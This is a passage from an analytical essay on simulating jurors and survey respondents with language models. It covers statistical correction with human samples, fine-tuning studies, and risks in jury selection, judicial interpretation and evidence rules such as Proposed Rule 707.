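Suppose that 21% of 10,000 simulated jurors convict. 200 people recruited from the same population also read the case, and 49% of them convict. When the model is given these 200 people's profiles, it convicts 22% of the time. The average gap is 49 − 22 = 27 percentage points, so the corrected conviction rate is 21 + 27 = 48%.

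The corrected rate is one percentage point lower than the rate among the 200 people. The model convicted slightly more often with their profiles than with the other 10,000, which suggests that the sample included slightly too many people inclined to convict. The model's general leniency doesn't affect the corrected rate, which would still be 48% if the model had convicted at rates of 72% and 71% instead of 22% and 21%.

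The simulation therefore contributes only information about how the sample differs from the population. If the model is bad at telling which people are more likely to convict, this information is mostly noise, and the correction should give it less weight:

weighted estimate = human average − λ × (model's average for the sample − model's average for all the other profiles).

With λ = 1, this is the formula above, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human answers. When simulated answers are plentiful, the best weight is r × σ_Y / σ_f, where r is the correlation between human and simulated answers across people, and σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the human and simulated answers. If r is 0.3 in the example, the best weight is about 0.36 and the estimate is 48.6%.

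### How many people a simulation is worth

With the best weight and many simulated answers, the correction removes a share r² of the variance that the human sample would otherwise have to average out. A sample of n people is then as precise as an ordinary sample of

n / (1 − r²).

For the 200 people in the example, this gives:

| Correlation between human and simulated answers | Equivalent number of people | Margin of error for the conviction rate |
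|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | ±6.9 points |
| 0.3 | 220 | ±6.6 points |
| 0.5 | 267 | ±6.0 points |
| 0.7 | 392 | ±4.9 points |

Without the weight (that is, with λ fixed at 1), the correction can make the estimate worse. If r is 0.3, the 200 people in the example then give only about as much precision as 168 people would without the correction. The full correction would help only if r were above 0.41.

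The example also can't reach the value of r in the last row if the model gives only a verdict for each profile. Even if everyone for whom the model chose a guilty verdict had also voted to convict, r would be only 0.54, because the model convicts much less often than people do. A builder can avoid this limit by recording the model's probability of convicting for each profile instead of a single verdict.

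Gains in practice have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and colleagues that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions.

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used four small models to simulate answers to three survey questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Depending on the method, the uncorrected averages were off by 35% to 86% of the true value. Correcting them with 100 human answers and the best weight on the simulated answers reduced the error to between 3% and 5%. Most of this improvement came from the human answers, because the best weights averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, which makes the corrected estimate close to the plain human average. The effective sample size grew by at most 14%, and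 usually by much less. With a weight of 1, every method was less precise than the human answers alone.

Hullman and colleagues also ask whether simulated answers are still worth using once a researcher has enough human answers to measure the model's error reliably. At r = 0.3, the researcher could recruit 20 more people instead. The correction makes more sense when each extra participant is expensive, as when mock jurors must watch a two-day trial.

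The method also makes no use of what models do best, predicting which version of a message or case will have more effect. For each version, the correction replaces the model's average with the human average, whether or not the model's was right. A model that predicted exactly how many points five accusers add to a guilt rating, but couldn't predict how individual jurors differ, would not improve the estimate.

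### Why demographic personas add so little

A simulation based on demographics can't predict verdicts better than the demographics themselves do. In the murder-trial study that found demographics accounted for 8% of the variance in verdicts, a model given every group's exact conviction rate would produce predictions that correlate with individual verdicts at √0.08, or about 0.28. Combining those predictions with verdicts from 200 people would give an estimate about as precise as one from 217 people without the model.

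That small gain also depends on how the builder records the answers. If the model draws one random verdict per persona, in the right proportions for each group, the correlation falls from 0.28 to 0.08, and the 200 people provide only as much information as 201 would without the correction. Random draws make a simulated sample realistically varied, but they add noise to the correction. Using the model's probability or averaging many runs per persona works better. If a model gives every persona the same answer, as Claude nearly did when a confession hid the defendant's name, its answers add nothing to the correction.

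In the most thorough test so far, Wei and Zhu (2026, *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*) corrected predictions for 83 questions from two large American surveys, one on opinions and one on health. The profiles without answers came from census data on more than three million people. The best language model for each survey increased the effective sample size by less than 3% on average, which for a sample of 200 would mean five or six extra people. Ordinary statistical models trained on other respondents' answers increased it by 7% to 12%. Estimates of how an answer varies with age, sex, education or race usually gained less than plain averages did.

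Some questions are much easier to predict from demographics than others. The statistical models gained about 35% for self-rated health, but only a few percent for many social and political attitudes. Verdicts are probably closer to the attitudes in how well demographics predict them.

Language models may still have an advantage in new cases, where there are no human answers to train a statistical model on. For self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated at 0.44 with people's answers, about the same as a statistical model trained on 1,000 people. With 100 people, the statistical model reached 0.33. A trial consultant with 200 mock jurors may therefore get better predictions from a language model than from a statistical model, if the profiles contain anything that predicts a verdict.

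Richer profiles should raise the correlation, but the builder needs them for the simulated jurors as well as for the calibration sample. Interviewing 10,000 people for two hours each to estimate one conviction rate would make little sense, because asking them for a verdict would be much quicker. The interviewing might be worthwhile for a company that keeps a permanent panel and reuses the interviews for many cases.

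### The right people and the right case

The calibration sample has to represent the population, because the method assumes that the model's average error is the same in both. Suppose the younger half of the jury pool convicts at 39% and the older half at 59%, so the true rate is 49%. If the model predicts 21% for everybody and the calibration sample contains only young people, the correction adds 18 points and gives 39%. Researchers can give more weight to underrepresented groups, but only if the sample includes some of their members. Wei and Zhu also warn that the method doesn't correct for people who decline to take part.

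The people must also judge the same case. In Harrington and Stillwell's confession study, Claude's ratings were about 4.4 points below people's when the confession hid the defendant's name and 0.5 points below with the other wordings. Applying the first correction to the other wordings would raise Claude's rating from 5.4 to 9.8 on a ten-point scale, while people's average was 5.9.

Applying the same correction to everyone can also make the estimate for a particular group worse. When Krsteski and colleagues did this in the diet survey, the error shrank in six of the seven groups they report but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. A lawyer interested in one group needs enough of its members in the calibration sample to correct that group separately.

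The number of people who need to answer a question depends on how much the model's errors vary from person to person. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes predicting this variation from earlier surveys that have both human and simulated answers. Before collecting any new answers, a researcher with a fixed budget could then assign more people to the questions predicted to be hardest to correct.

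If the calibration sample consists of mock jurors, the method estimates how mock jurors would vote, not how real jurors would. It also corrects only the average and leaves the individual answers unchanged. The 10,000 simulated jurors in the example still convict at 21%, so a simulated deliberation among twelve of them would start with the original error.

### Fine-tuning on mock jurors' answers

Correcting simulated answers leaves the model unchanged, unlike fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as people's answers in surveys or experiments.

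Harrington and Stillwell fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on about 1,200 answers from their mock jurors. They paired each question with its average or most common answer, then ran the confession scenarios again. They report that the model's answers to several questions were statistically consistent with the human ones, and that smaller gaps remained on others. The model also followed the instructions without the refusals they had encountered with commercial models.

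This is weak evidence that the model would work on another case, because Harrington and Stillwell had no separate validation set. They plan to create one, and to report confidence intervals, once they have more than 5,000 answers. The model may have learned only the answers to the four wordings it trained on. A table of the four human averages would match those averages perfectly, but it could not predict the answers to a fifth wording.

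A footnote gives an average error of 0.31 points, but it is unclear whether the model achieved this or might with more data. Either way, the figure isn't comparable with GPT-4.1's error of 2.52, which was for individual jurors. A model given five demographic facts about a person could not plausibly predict that person's answers to within 0.31 points, so the figure presumably comes from comparing averages.

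Training on a single answer per question also teaches the model to ignore disagreement. In the sexual-assault experiment, 49% of people convicted, so a model trained only on the most common verdict, not guilty, would learn to always acquit.

### Training on the whole range of answers

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, avoided this problem by training models on the share of people who gave each answer. The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

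Σ p × ln(p/q), summed over the possible answers,

where p is the share of people who gave an answer and q is the model's probability for it. The result is zero when the two match exactly. If 49% of people convict, a model that puts the probability of conviction at 21% scores 0.19, and one that puts it at 1% scores 1.57. The measure therefore heavily penalises a model that treats a common answer as nearly impossible.

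The researchers used 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with separate results for 22 groups of Americans. They tested four open models on questions about new topics and from another organisation's survey. Compared with the best alternative methods, fine-tuning reduced the distance between simulated and human answers by 32% to 46% on the new topics and 39% to 42% on the other survey. The best model was still about three times as far from the human answers as a second sample of people would be.

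The models also learned to use the group label. Before fine-tuning, one model's predictions of a group's answers were no more accurate when the prompt named that group than when it named another. Afterwards, its predictions were closest when the prompt named the right group or a similar one. This was also true for education groups absent from the training data.

A quarter of the data produced about three-quarters of the improvement, so closing the remaining gap could take far more data. Suh and colleagues estimate that with a dataset 25 times as large, one of their models would still be more than twice as far from human answers as two human samples are expected to be from each other.

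Such training could restore the disagreement within groups, but it can't show which members hold which view.

Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on individual answers from experiments. On studies that the model had never seen, the match with the distributions of human answers improved by 26% over the same model without fine-tuning. When the training included some versions of an experiment, the match on its other versions improved by 71%. This suggests that jury researchers could test a few versions of a case on people and use a fine-tuned model to explore the rest. But part of the 71% improvement probably comes from learning how people generally answer that question, so it doesn't show that the model predicts the differences between versions well.

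*Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) used unpublished data from 929 Americans who played attackers choosing between two defended targets. Each player estimated the chances that new security was in place at the first target, the second or both, and then decided whether to attack. Human players gave 340 different sets of estimates, but GPT-4.1 with demographic personas gave only 19 and nearly always attacked the target it had rated more likely to be protected.

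Fine-tuning on data from about 30 people in one version of the experiment increased the number of different sets to between 244 and 374, depending on how the researchers chose the people. It also at least halved the distance from the human distributions and made the model's attacks more consistent with its estimates. But no fine-tuned model reliably reproduced the original study's treatment effects, even when the training data covered every version.

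### Centaur and its critics

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They claim that the resulting model, Centaur, can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

Unlike Harrington and Stillwell, Centaur's developers kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data. Centaur predicted the held-out participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments that had such a model for comparison. It also did better than the original Llama on experiments outside its training data, including a familiar task with a new story, one with an extra option and a set of logic problems.

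Critics doubt that Centaur understands the tasks. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four experiments or replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate choices.

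The false instruction is not an entirely fair test, because the text still showed the participant's earlier choices. Many of those choices contradicted the order to answer "J", so ignoring the order could make predictions more accurate. Centaur also did significantly better with the real instructions, so it must use them to some extent. But if it can predict so well without them, its accuracy is poor evidence that it would respond correctly to a change in the instructions. This is a serious concern for jury research, which often tests whether a judge's instruction changes the verdict.

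Other critics tested whether Centaur has human limitations. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that it recalled more digits than people do. Reaction times hardly matter for a synthetic juror, but memory does, because real jurors forget testimony. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing a mechanism. This is a good reason not to call it a theory of the mind, but a lawyer who only wants a forecast may not need a mechanism.

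Most of Centaur's tests gave the model a person's earlier choices in the same task before it predicted the next one. This is the bigger obstacle for legal use, because a juror gives only one verdict, so the model would have no earlier verdicts to learn from.

Newer fine-tuned models also need information about the individual. The small Qwen model that Park and colleagues trained did much better with interviews and surveys than with demographics alone.

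### Dividing human answers between training and correction

Fine-tuning alone doesn't provide the guarantee that Hullman and colleagues want for confirmatory work, because a fine-tuned model can still make errors related to the feature under study. Researchers can combine fine-tuning with correction, but they can't simply use the same human answers for both. A model usually fits the people it was trained on better than others, so using their answers for correction would underestimate the gap between simulated and human answers.

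Krsteski and colleagues compared ways of dividing 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction. The estimate was closest to the truth with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using a larger share for fine-tuning appeared to offer more precision on average, but the results were less accurate and varied more from run to run.

Wei and Zhu describe a way to use every human answer both to train the model and to correct its predictions. The researcher divides the participants into several groups, trains a model on all but one group, and predicts the answers of the group left out. This is repeated for each group, so no model predicts the answers of people it was trained on. But calculating a valid margin of error requires further assumptions, and fine-tuning a large language model several times takes more computation than refitting a simple statistical model.

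A trial team with only 200 mock jurors should probably use all of their answers to correct the simulated ones. If it wants a fine-tuned model, it can start with one that somebody else has trained on other people's answers.

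## Use in trial preparation, jury selection and court decisions

Lawyers can use synthetic jurors to rehearse a case or to decide whom to keep off a jury, and judges could use them to estimate what jurors or the public would think. A bad simulation does the least harm in rehearsal, because the lawyer can discard its advice. It does more harm in jury selection, because a person struck from a jury can't get the seat back, and the most in a court ruling, which can bind people in later cases.

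### Rehearsing a case

Several companies sell simulated juries to lawyers. Harrington and Stillwell name SyntheticJuror.ai and Jury Analyst among those that claim to simulate reactions to a case from demographic profiles, a summary of the trial or a witness's testimony. JuryLab predicts decisions from facial expressions during video presentations of a trial. Harrington and Stillwell object that JuryLab and many similar tools are proprietary, and that nobody has compared them with representative data on jurors or published accuracy figures.

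The evidence vendors publish is limited. Reeves and Yeykelis say their AI jurors were about a hundred times faster than a live mock trial, but they compared them with only one human jury.

Little is public about which law firms use these products. Rabb (2026), in *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving up Verdicts, Settlements*, reports that a growing number of American injury firms use AI to analyse both sides' arguments and hire online mock juries of up to 1,200 people. The best-funded firms in that article therefore still pay for human mock jurors. A panel of 1,200 has a margin of error under three percentage points. Rabb's informants aren't neutral, since they include insurers and defence lawyers who blame these methods for larger awards.

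In *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation*, Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri (2026) suggest using simulated respondents to find unclear or leading questions and to decide whether a human survey is worth its cost. The three work for The Brattle Group, an economic consultancy that carries out surveys for lawsuits. They expect simulation to replace some pilot studies but don't propose it as evidence.

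Using a model to check the wording of questions is sensible, because a person can read the problems it identifies and judge whether they are real. Weemaes and colleagues also suggest simulating small or scattered populations to see whether subgroups are likely to differ. That is riskier, because models with demographic personas tend to exaggerate differences between groups. A lawyer could pay for a large survey to look for a difference that exists only in the model's output.

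Weemaes and colleagues also note that people often give survey answers that make them look good. A model trained on such answers might repeat or worsen the distortion, and the researchers are running a study to test this. Jury research has the same problem, since few people will tell a researcher that a defendant's race affected their verdict.

### Cheap feedback for people who can't afford a mock trial

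The strongest argument for these tools is that most litigants have nothing better. Arbel argues that simulation would give poor litigants a rough substitute for the mock juries that only wealthy parties can buy. Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, make a similar case for software that predicts jurors' verdicts, because public defenders, legal aid organisations and many small firms can't afford jury consultants.

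Inaccurate feedback from simulated jurors can be worse than none. In the sexual-assault experiment, models from 2024 convicted 21% of the time and people 49%. A defendant who turned down a plea bargain because of the lower figure would have badly misjudged the risk of going to trial. Poor clients have the most to gain from cheap simulation, but they probably couldn't afford to check its results with human mock jurors, as a wealthy client could.

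Supporters can reply that a lawyer doesn't have to use the simulated conviction rate. A public defender could ask the model which part of the story is confusing, what objections a sceptical juror might raise, or which of two opening statements works better. Models have ranked messages fairly well in survey experiments, and the lawyer can judge an objection on its merits, whatever its source. This reply seems right to me, but it supports a much narrower use than forecasting the verdict.

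### How well consultants predict jurors

The Holland & Hart post favours experienced consultants over models but accepts AI as a source of ideas. Consultants compete with the software, so their view needs the same scrutiny as a vendor's. According to Murthy and colleagues, trial consulting has no uniform credentials, and the few studies that have tested whether consultants do better than chance have had mixed results.

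Murthy and colleagues ran such a test with 410 online mock jurors. The jurors filled in a questionnaire about their background, experience and attitudes, read a summary of a wrongful-termination case and chose a side. Three professional consultants read the questionnaires and predicted each juror's choice. The researchers also trained two simple programs on 273 of the jurors. One was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the other was k-nearest neighbours, which copies the verdicts of the most similar jurors. The remaining 137 jurors served as the test:

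| Method | Correct predictions out of 137 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing that the juror sides with the plaintiff | 78 | 57% |
| Majority vote of the three consultants | 95 | 69% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 109 | 80% |
| Random forest | 112 | 82% |

The first row follows from the paper's precision and recall figures. The abstract still has the letter "N" in place of the sample size, but the study reports real data, and its accuracy figures and statistical tests all correspond to the same whole numbers of jurors.

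The consultants did better than the simple guess, so they had some skill, though it was limited. The comparison with the programs was not entirely fair, because the programs had learned from 273 other people's verdicts in the same case, which the consultants never saw, although Murthy and colleagues say that both had identical information. The researchers also excluded jurors who chose neither side, who were probably the hardest to predict.

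Neither program was a language model, so the study doesn't show that synthetic jurors predict better than consultants. Like the consultants, a synthetic juror in a new case has no verdicts to learn from. If it has only a demographic profile, it has less useful information than they did, because attitudes provided nearly all the predictive power in this study. Adding race and gender did not change either program's accuracy.

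The result may matter most to firms that already hire hundreds of mock jurors. Without using a language model, they could train an ordinary classifier on the mock jurors' verdicts and apply it to the real jury pool's questionnaires, if the court allows detailed ones. That would widen the gap between rich and poor litigants.

### Striking jurors by race or sex

Before an American trial, the judge or the lawyers question prospective jurors in a stage called voir dire. Lawyers can ask the judge to remove anyone who can't be impartial. Each side usually also gets a limited number of peremptory strikes, which let it remove people without giving a reason.

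In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not strike jurors because of their race. The prosecutor in that case had struck all four Black people in the pool, and an all-white jury then convicted a Black defendant. The Court later extended the rule to defence lawyers and civil trials. In *J.E.B. v. Alabama* (1994), it extended the rule to sex, after the state had used nine of its ten strikes against men in a paternity case.

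Alabama had argued that men might sympathise with the alleged father. The Court answered that even a stereotype with some truth in it can't justify striking jurors because of their sex. Such a strike would therefore be unlawful however accurate a model's demographic predictions were.

A lawyer who suspects discrimination has to point to facts that suggest it, such as a pattern of strikes. The other side must then give a neutral reason, and the judge decides whether that reason is genuine. Simulation could make discrimination harder to detect. A lawyer could enter each prospective juror's race, sex, age and job into a model, strike those it rates as most hostile, and tell the judge that the software gave them bad scores. That reason sounds neutral, but the scores may have come from the jurors' race. The lawyer might not even know this if the product adds demographic details by itself.

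Exaggerated group differences make the problem worse. In the earlier invented example, with four mock jurors in each of two groups, a defence lawyer who struck the four people most inclined to convict would remove two from each group. A lawyer who relied on the synthetic jurors would instead strike all four people in group A.

Murthy and colleagues' results suggest that leaving race and sex out of the profile may not reduce accuracy, at least in a case like theirs. It may not prevent discrimination, however, because other answers can act as proxies for race. One of the random forest's most important questions was whether diversity initiatives are unfair, and answers to it probably differ by race. Lawyers are generally allowed to strike people for their attitudes, so a judge would have to work out whether the attitude was the real reason. Murthy and colleagues did not check whether their programs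 treated groups differently, and they say that anyone who wants to use such tools in court should check this first.

Supporters could argue that discrimination is easier to prove when lawyers use software instead of hunches, because the prompts leave a record. A judge could rerun the same profile with a different race and see whether the score changed. But lawyers' trial preparation is generally confidential, so this advantage would depend on judges ordering disclosure.

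Lawyers can also build profiles of potential jurors that go well beyond demographics. Nick Kosiavelon, a defence lawyer whom Rabb interviewed, described a brain-injury trial against Morgan & Morgan, a national injury firm. Within an hour of seeing the list of potential jurors, the firm's lawyers seemed to have the jurors' social media posts, property records, education and employment on laptops. Kosiavelon was the firm's opponent, and Rabb could not reach the firm for comment. Such details might improve predictions about individuals, as interviews do, but people called for jury service haven't agreed to supply them for that purpose.

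### The reasonable juror

Judges often have to predict what jurors would do. Before a civil trial, a judge may have to decide whether a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff, and, after a conviction, whether any rational juror could have found guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

Rulings on co-defendants' confessions can depend heavily on these predictions. *Bruton* rests on the view that jurors can't ignore a confession that names the defendant, even if the judge tells them to. In *Richardson v. Marsh* (1987), the Court assumed that they can follow such an instruction when the confession doesn't mention the defendant and only later evidence links the defendant to it. In *Gray*, the Court reasoned that a juror who wonders whose name a blank replaces need only look up at the defendant in the courtroom. In *Samia*, the majority accepted a confession that replaced the defendant's name with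 "the other person", though the dissenting justices thought jurors would realize just as easily that the phrase meant the defendant.

Harrington and Stillwell cite Stillwell's 2025 argument that data on how jurors actually read edited confessions should inform these rulings. The argument is a good one for data from people, but simulated data could have misled the courts on this point, because Claude Sonnet 4 largely missed an inference that human mock jurors drew. Harrington and Stillwell warn that if courts mistake such output for the community's intuition, legal doctrine may come to reflect "machine-generated caricatures" of human reasoning. They still hope that a model trained on mock jurors' answers could help judges.

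Even accurate data might not settle these cases. In *Richardson*, the Court called the assumption that jurors follow instructions a practical compromise and admitted that it might not always be true. A judge could therefore accept that many jurors identify "the other person" and still apply the rule. The Court also gave little weight to studies of human mock jurors in *Lockhart v. McCree*, and studies of simulated jurors would probably persuade it even less.

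As with reasonableness, the spread of opinion can matter more than the average. A conviction can stand if a rational juror could have voted for it, even if most jurors would have acquitted.

### Judge Newsom and the trampoline

The best-known use of chatbots by an American judge concerned the meaning of words. James Snell, a landscaper, had installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's garden. According to Judge Branch's (2024) opinion for the appeal court in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, Snell's insurer refused to defend him when somebody sued over the trampoline. The parties argued about whether the trampoline, its retaining wall and its wooden cap counted as "landscaping".

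Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion, which EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024) reprints. He had asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard about the ordinary meaning of the word, but their answers didn't affect the outcome because the court decided for the insurer on another ground. AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings* quotes his conclusion that models might supply "additional datapoints" alongside dictionaries and other tools.

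Later in 2024, in *United States v. Deleon*, Newsom asked language models about the phrase "physically restrained". He put the same question to the models several times to see how the answers varied, and again presented the models as a complement to other methods, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Sequel’ Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024).

The argument for using models is that they learn from a vast amount of everyday writing, whereas dictionaries often have no entry for a phrase of several words. *Extraordinary Meaning* (2025), a student note in a Georgetown law journal, argues that practical problems make widespread use undesirable for now, but predicts that the practice will spread anyway and recommends safeguards. According to Justia's *Circuit Judge Proposes Using AI-Powered LLMs to Interpret Legal Texts*, Newsom also proposed trying several prompts and models,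 keeping a record of them, and seeking training data from a more representative cross-section of Americans.

Newsom asked what a phrase means without asking the model to answer as members of a population, so his queries did not use synthetic jurors. Repeating the queries shows how consistent a model's answers are, but not how much English speakers agree, because a chatbot could give the same answer every time to a question that divides the public.

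A survey would measure that disagreement directly, and the trampoline question is short enough to put to a few hundred people online. Simulation is easier to justify when the human alternative is a two-day mock trial. A party that offers a survey also has to present its method, which the other side can attack, but when a judge questions a chatbot privately, the parties may first learn of it from the decision.

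### Simulated opinion as evidence

A party could instead hire an expert to present a synthetic survey. Courts might come to accept such surveys, as they did ordinary ones. Diamond, Kugler and Druckman (2025) write in *Reference Guide on Survey Research* that sixty years ago it was unsettled whether courts could accept ordinary surveys, partly because of doubts about sampling. Courts now use them in many kinds of case, especially trademark and advertising disputes.

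Diamond and colleagues list what a party should report about a survey. Some of it is easy for a synthetic survey, and some has no real equivalent:

| What the party should report | What a synthetic survey can offer |
|---|---|
| A relevant population | The builder can define it precisely |
| A suitable way of drawing the sample | Profiles from a representative dataset, although none of those people answers |
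| The response rate and how well the sample represents the population | A count of the model's refusals, which says nothing about people who decline surveys |
| Evidence that respondents were attentive and honest | Consistent answers, which can be consistently wrong |
| Possible sources of bias | A comparison with people's answers to the same or very similar questions |

The last row is the most important. An expert needs good human answers to the same question to show how far the simulation is from the truth. The expert can then present those answers on their own or use the simulation to make them slightly more precise.

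Federal Rule of Evidence 703 is another obstacle, because it requires courts to ask whether experts in the field reasonably rely on that type of data. An opponent could quote Weemaes and colleagues, experts in litigation surveys who recommend synthetic surveys only for exploration.

For some questions, such as whether a local jury pool is too biased for a fair trial, a simulation would be a poor choice even if models improved. Diamond and colleagues mention a 2021 criminal case in which a survey helped to determine this. A model trained before the crime has no data on what local people have since heard about it. A builder could add news reports to the prompt, but would then have to guess who had read them and what those readers believed.

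### Rule 707 and the rulings of 2026

The federal judiciary has been considering Proposed Rule 707, which would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert and the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, as Rule 702 already requires for expert testimony.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force and may never be. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* records that the advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft for public comment, which ran from August 2025 to February 2026. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to move the draft forward. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the committee revised the draft and wanted to hear from technology experts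 first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving slowly toward shelving the project, amid concerns about the burden on lawyers and how to define AI.

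Commenters disagree about whether parties already present AI evidence without experts. A witness at a January hearing, whose testimony U.S. Courts (2026) published, had searched for cases in which a party offered a generative model's conclusions without an expert, and found none. Furman reports that other commenters, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties already present AI evidence this way, especially in criminal cases.

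The delay matters less for synthetic surveys than for many other kinds of AI evidence, because an expert would normally present them. Furman notes that Rule 702 already applies when a testifying expert uses AI to reach a conclusion. A judge might still ask the questions in the draft's explanatory note, such as whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether others can reproduce the output. Someone who simulated jurors with a commercial model would struggle with all three, since developers rarely publish their training data and sometimes withdraw old versions. An expert who had tested an open model on similar cases would find them easier to answer.

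No American court appears to have ruled in 2026 on whether simulated public opinion is admissible. The closest decisions and disputes concern other uses of AI by experts. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) describes a case in which a lawyer used two AI tools while helping to prepare expert reports, and the tools invented some of the citations. The court excluded an expert's report as unreliable under Rule 702. The ruling concerned a failure to check sources, so it does not settle how a court would treat a carefully tested simulation.

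Mealey's *Authors* (2026) reports that authors in a California copyright case defended an expert who had used a language model to test whether another model memorises books. They argued that using the model was no reason to exclude the expert's opinion. Even if the judge agrees, the ruling would concern measuring a model's output, which is a different task from estimating what people think.

### Objections to accurate simulations

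Some objections would remain even if a model predicted every answer correctly. One is that simulation lets courts attribute views to groups without asking their members. A survey respondent agrees to take part, can say that a question is badly framed, and can change their mind. No real woman has these chances when a model simulates a 60-year-old Black woman and a court uses the answers to report what Black women think.

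Arbel's best reply is that judges already speak for the public without evidence, and that simulation would at least make their assumptions easier to challenge. Simulation might also draw attention to groups that a small survey would miss. This reply is persuasive when simulation leads someone to ask those groups, but much weaker when it replaces asking them.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to court rulings, expert evidence and government decisions that treat simulated views as a group's own. It also applies to jury selection, where someone could ask the prospective juror in person. It has little force against a lawyer who privately rehearses an argument, or a researcher who clearly labels the answers as a model's.

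Another objection is that juries exist partly so that citizens can take part in government. In *Powers v. Ohio* (1991), the Supreme Court said that, apart from voting, jury service is the most significant opportunity most citizens have to participate in democracy. Predicting a verdict, even accurately, doesn't give citizens that opportunity. The objection applies fully to replacing jurors with AI, as in the North Carolina mock trial. It also applies when a judge relies on a simulation to rule that no reasonable jury could disagree, because the case then ends without a jury.

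Using language models in jury selection would leave the number of jurors unchanged, because another citizen replaces each person who is struck. But if many lawyers used the same software, it could keep excluding the same kinds of people. Using the models in trial preparation leaves the jury in place. Better forecasts might persuade more parties to settle, so that fewer cases reach a jury, but human mock trials might have the same effect.

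Supporters can argue that most disputes never reach a jury, so a simulation could bring some lay opinion into decisions that now have none. An accurate simulation would add information, but it would give citizens no power over the result, because a judge could disregard it in a way that a judge cannot disregard a jury's acquittal.
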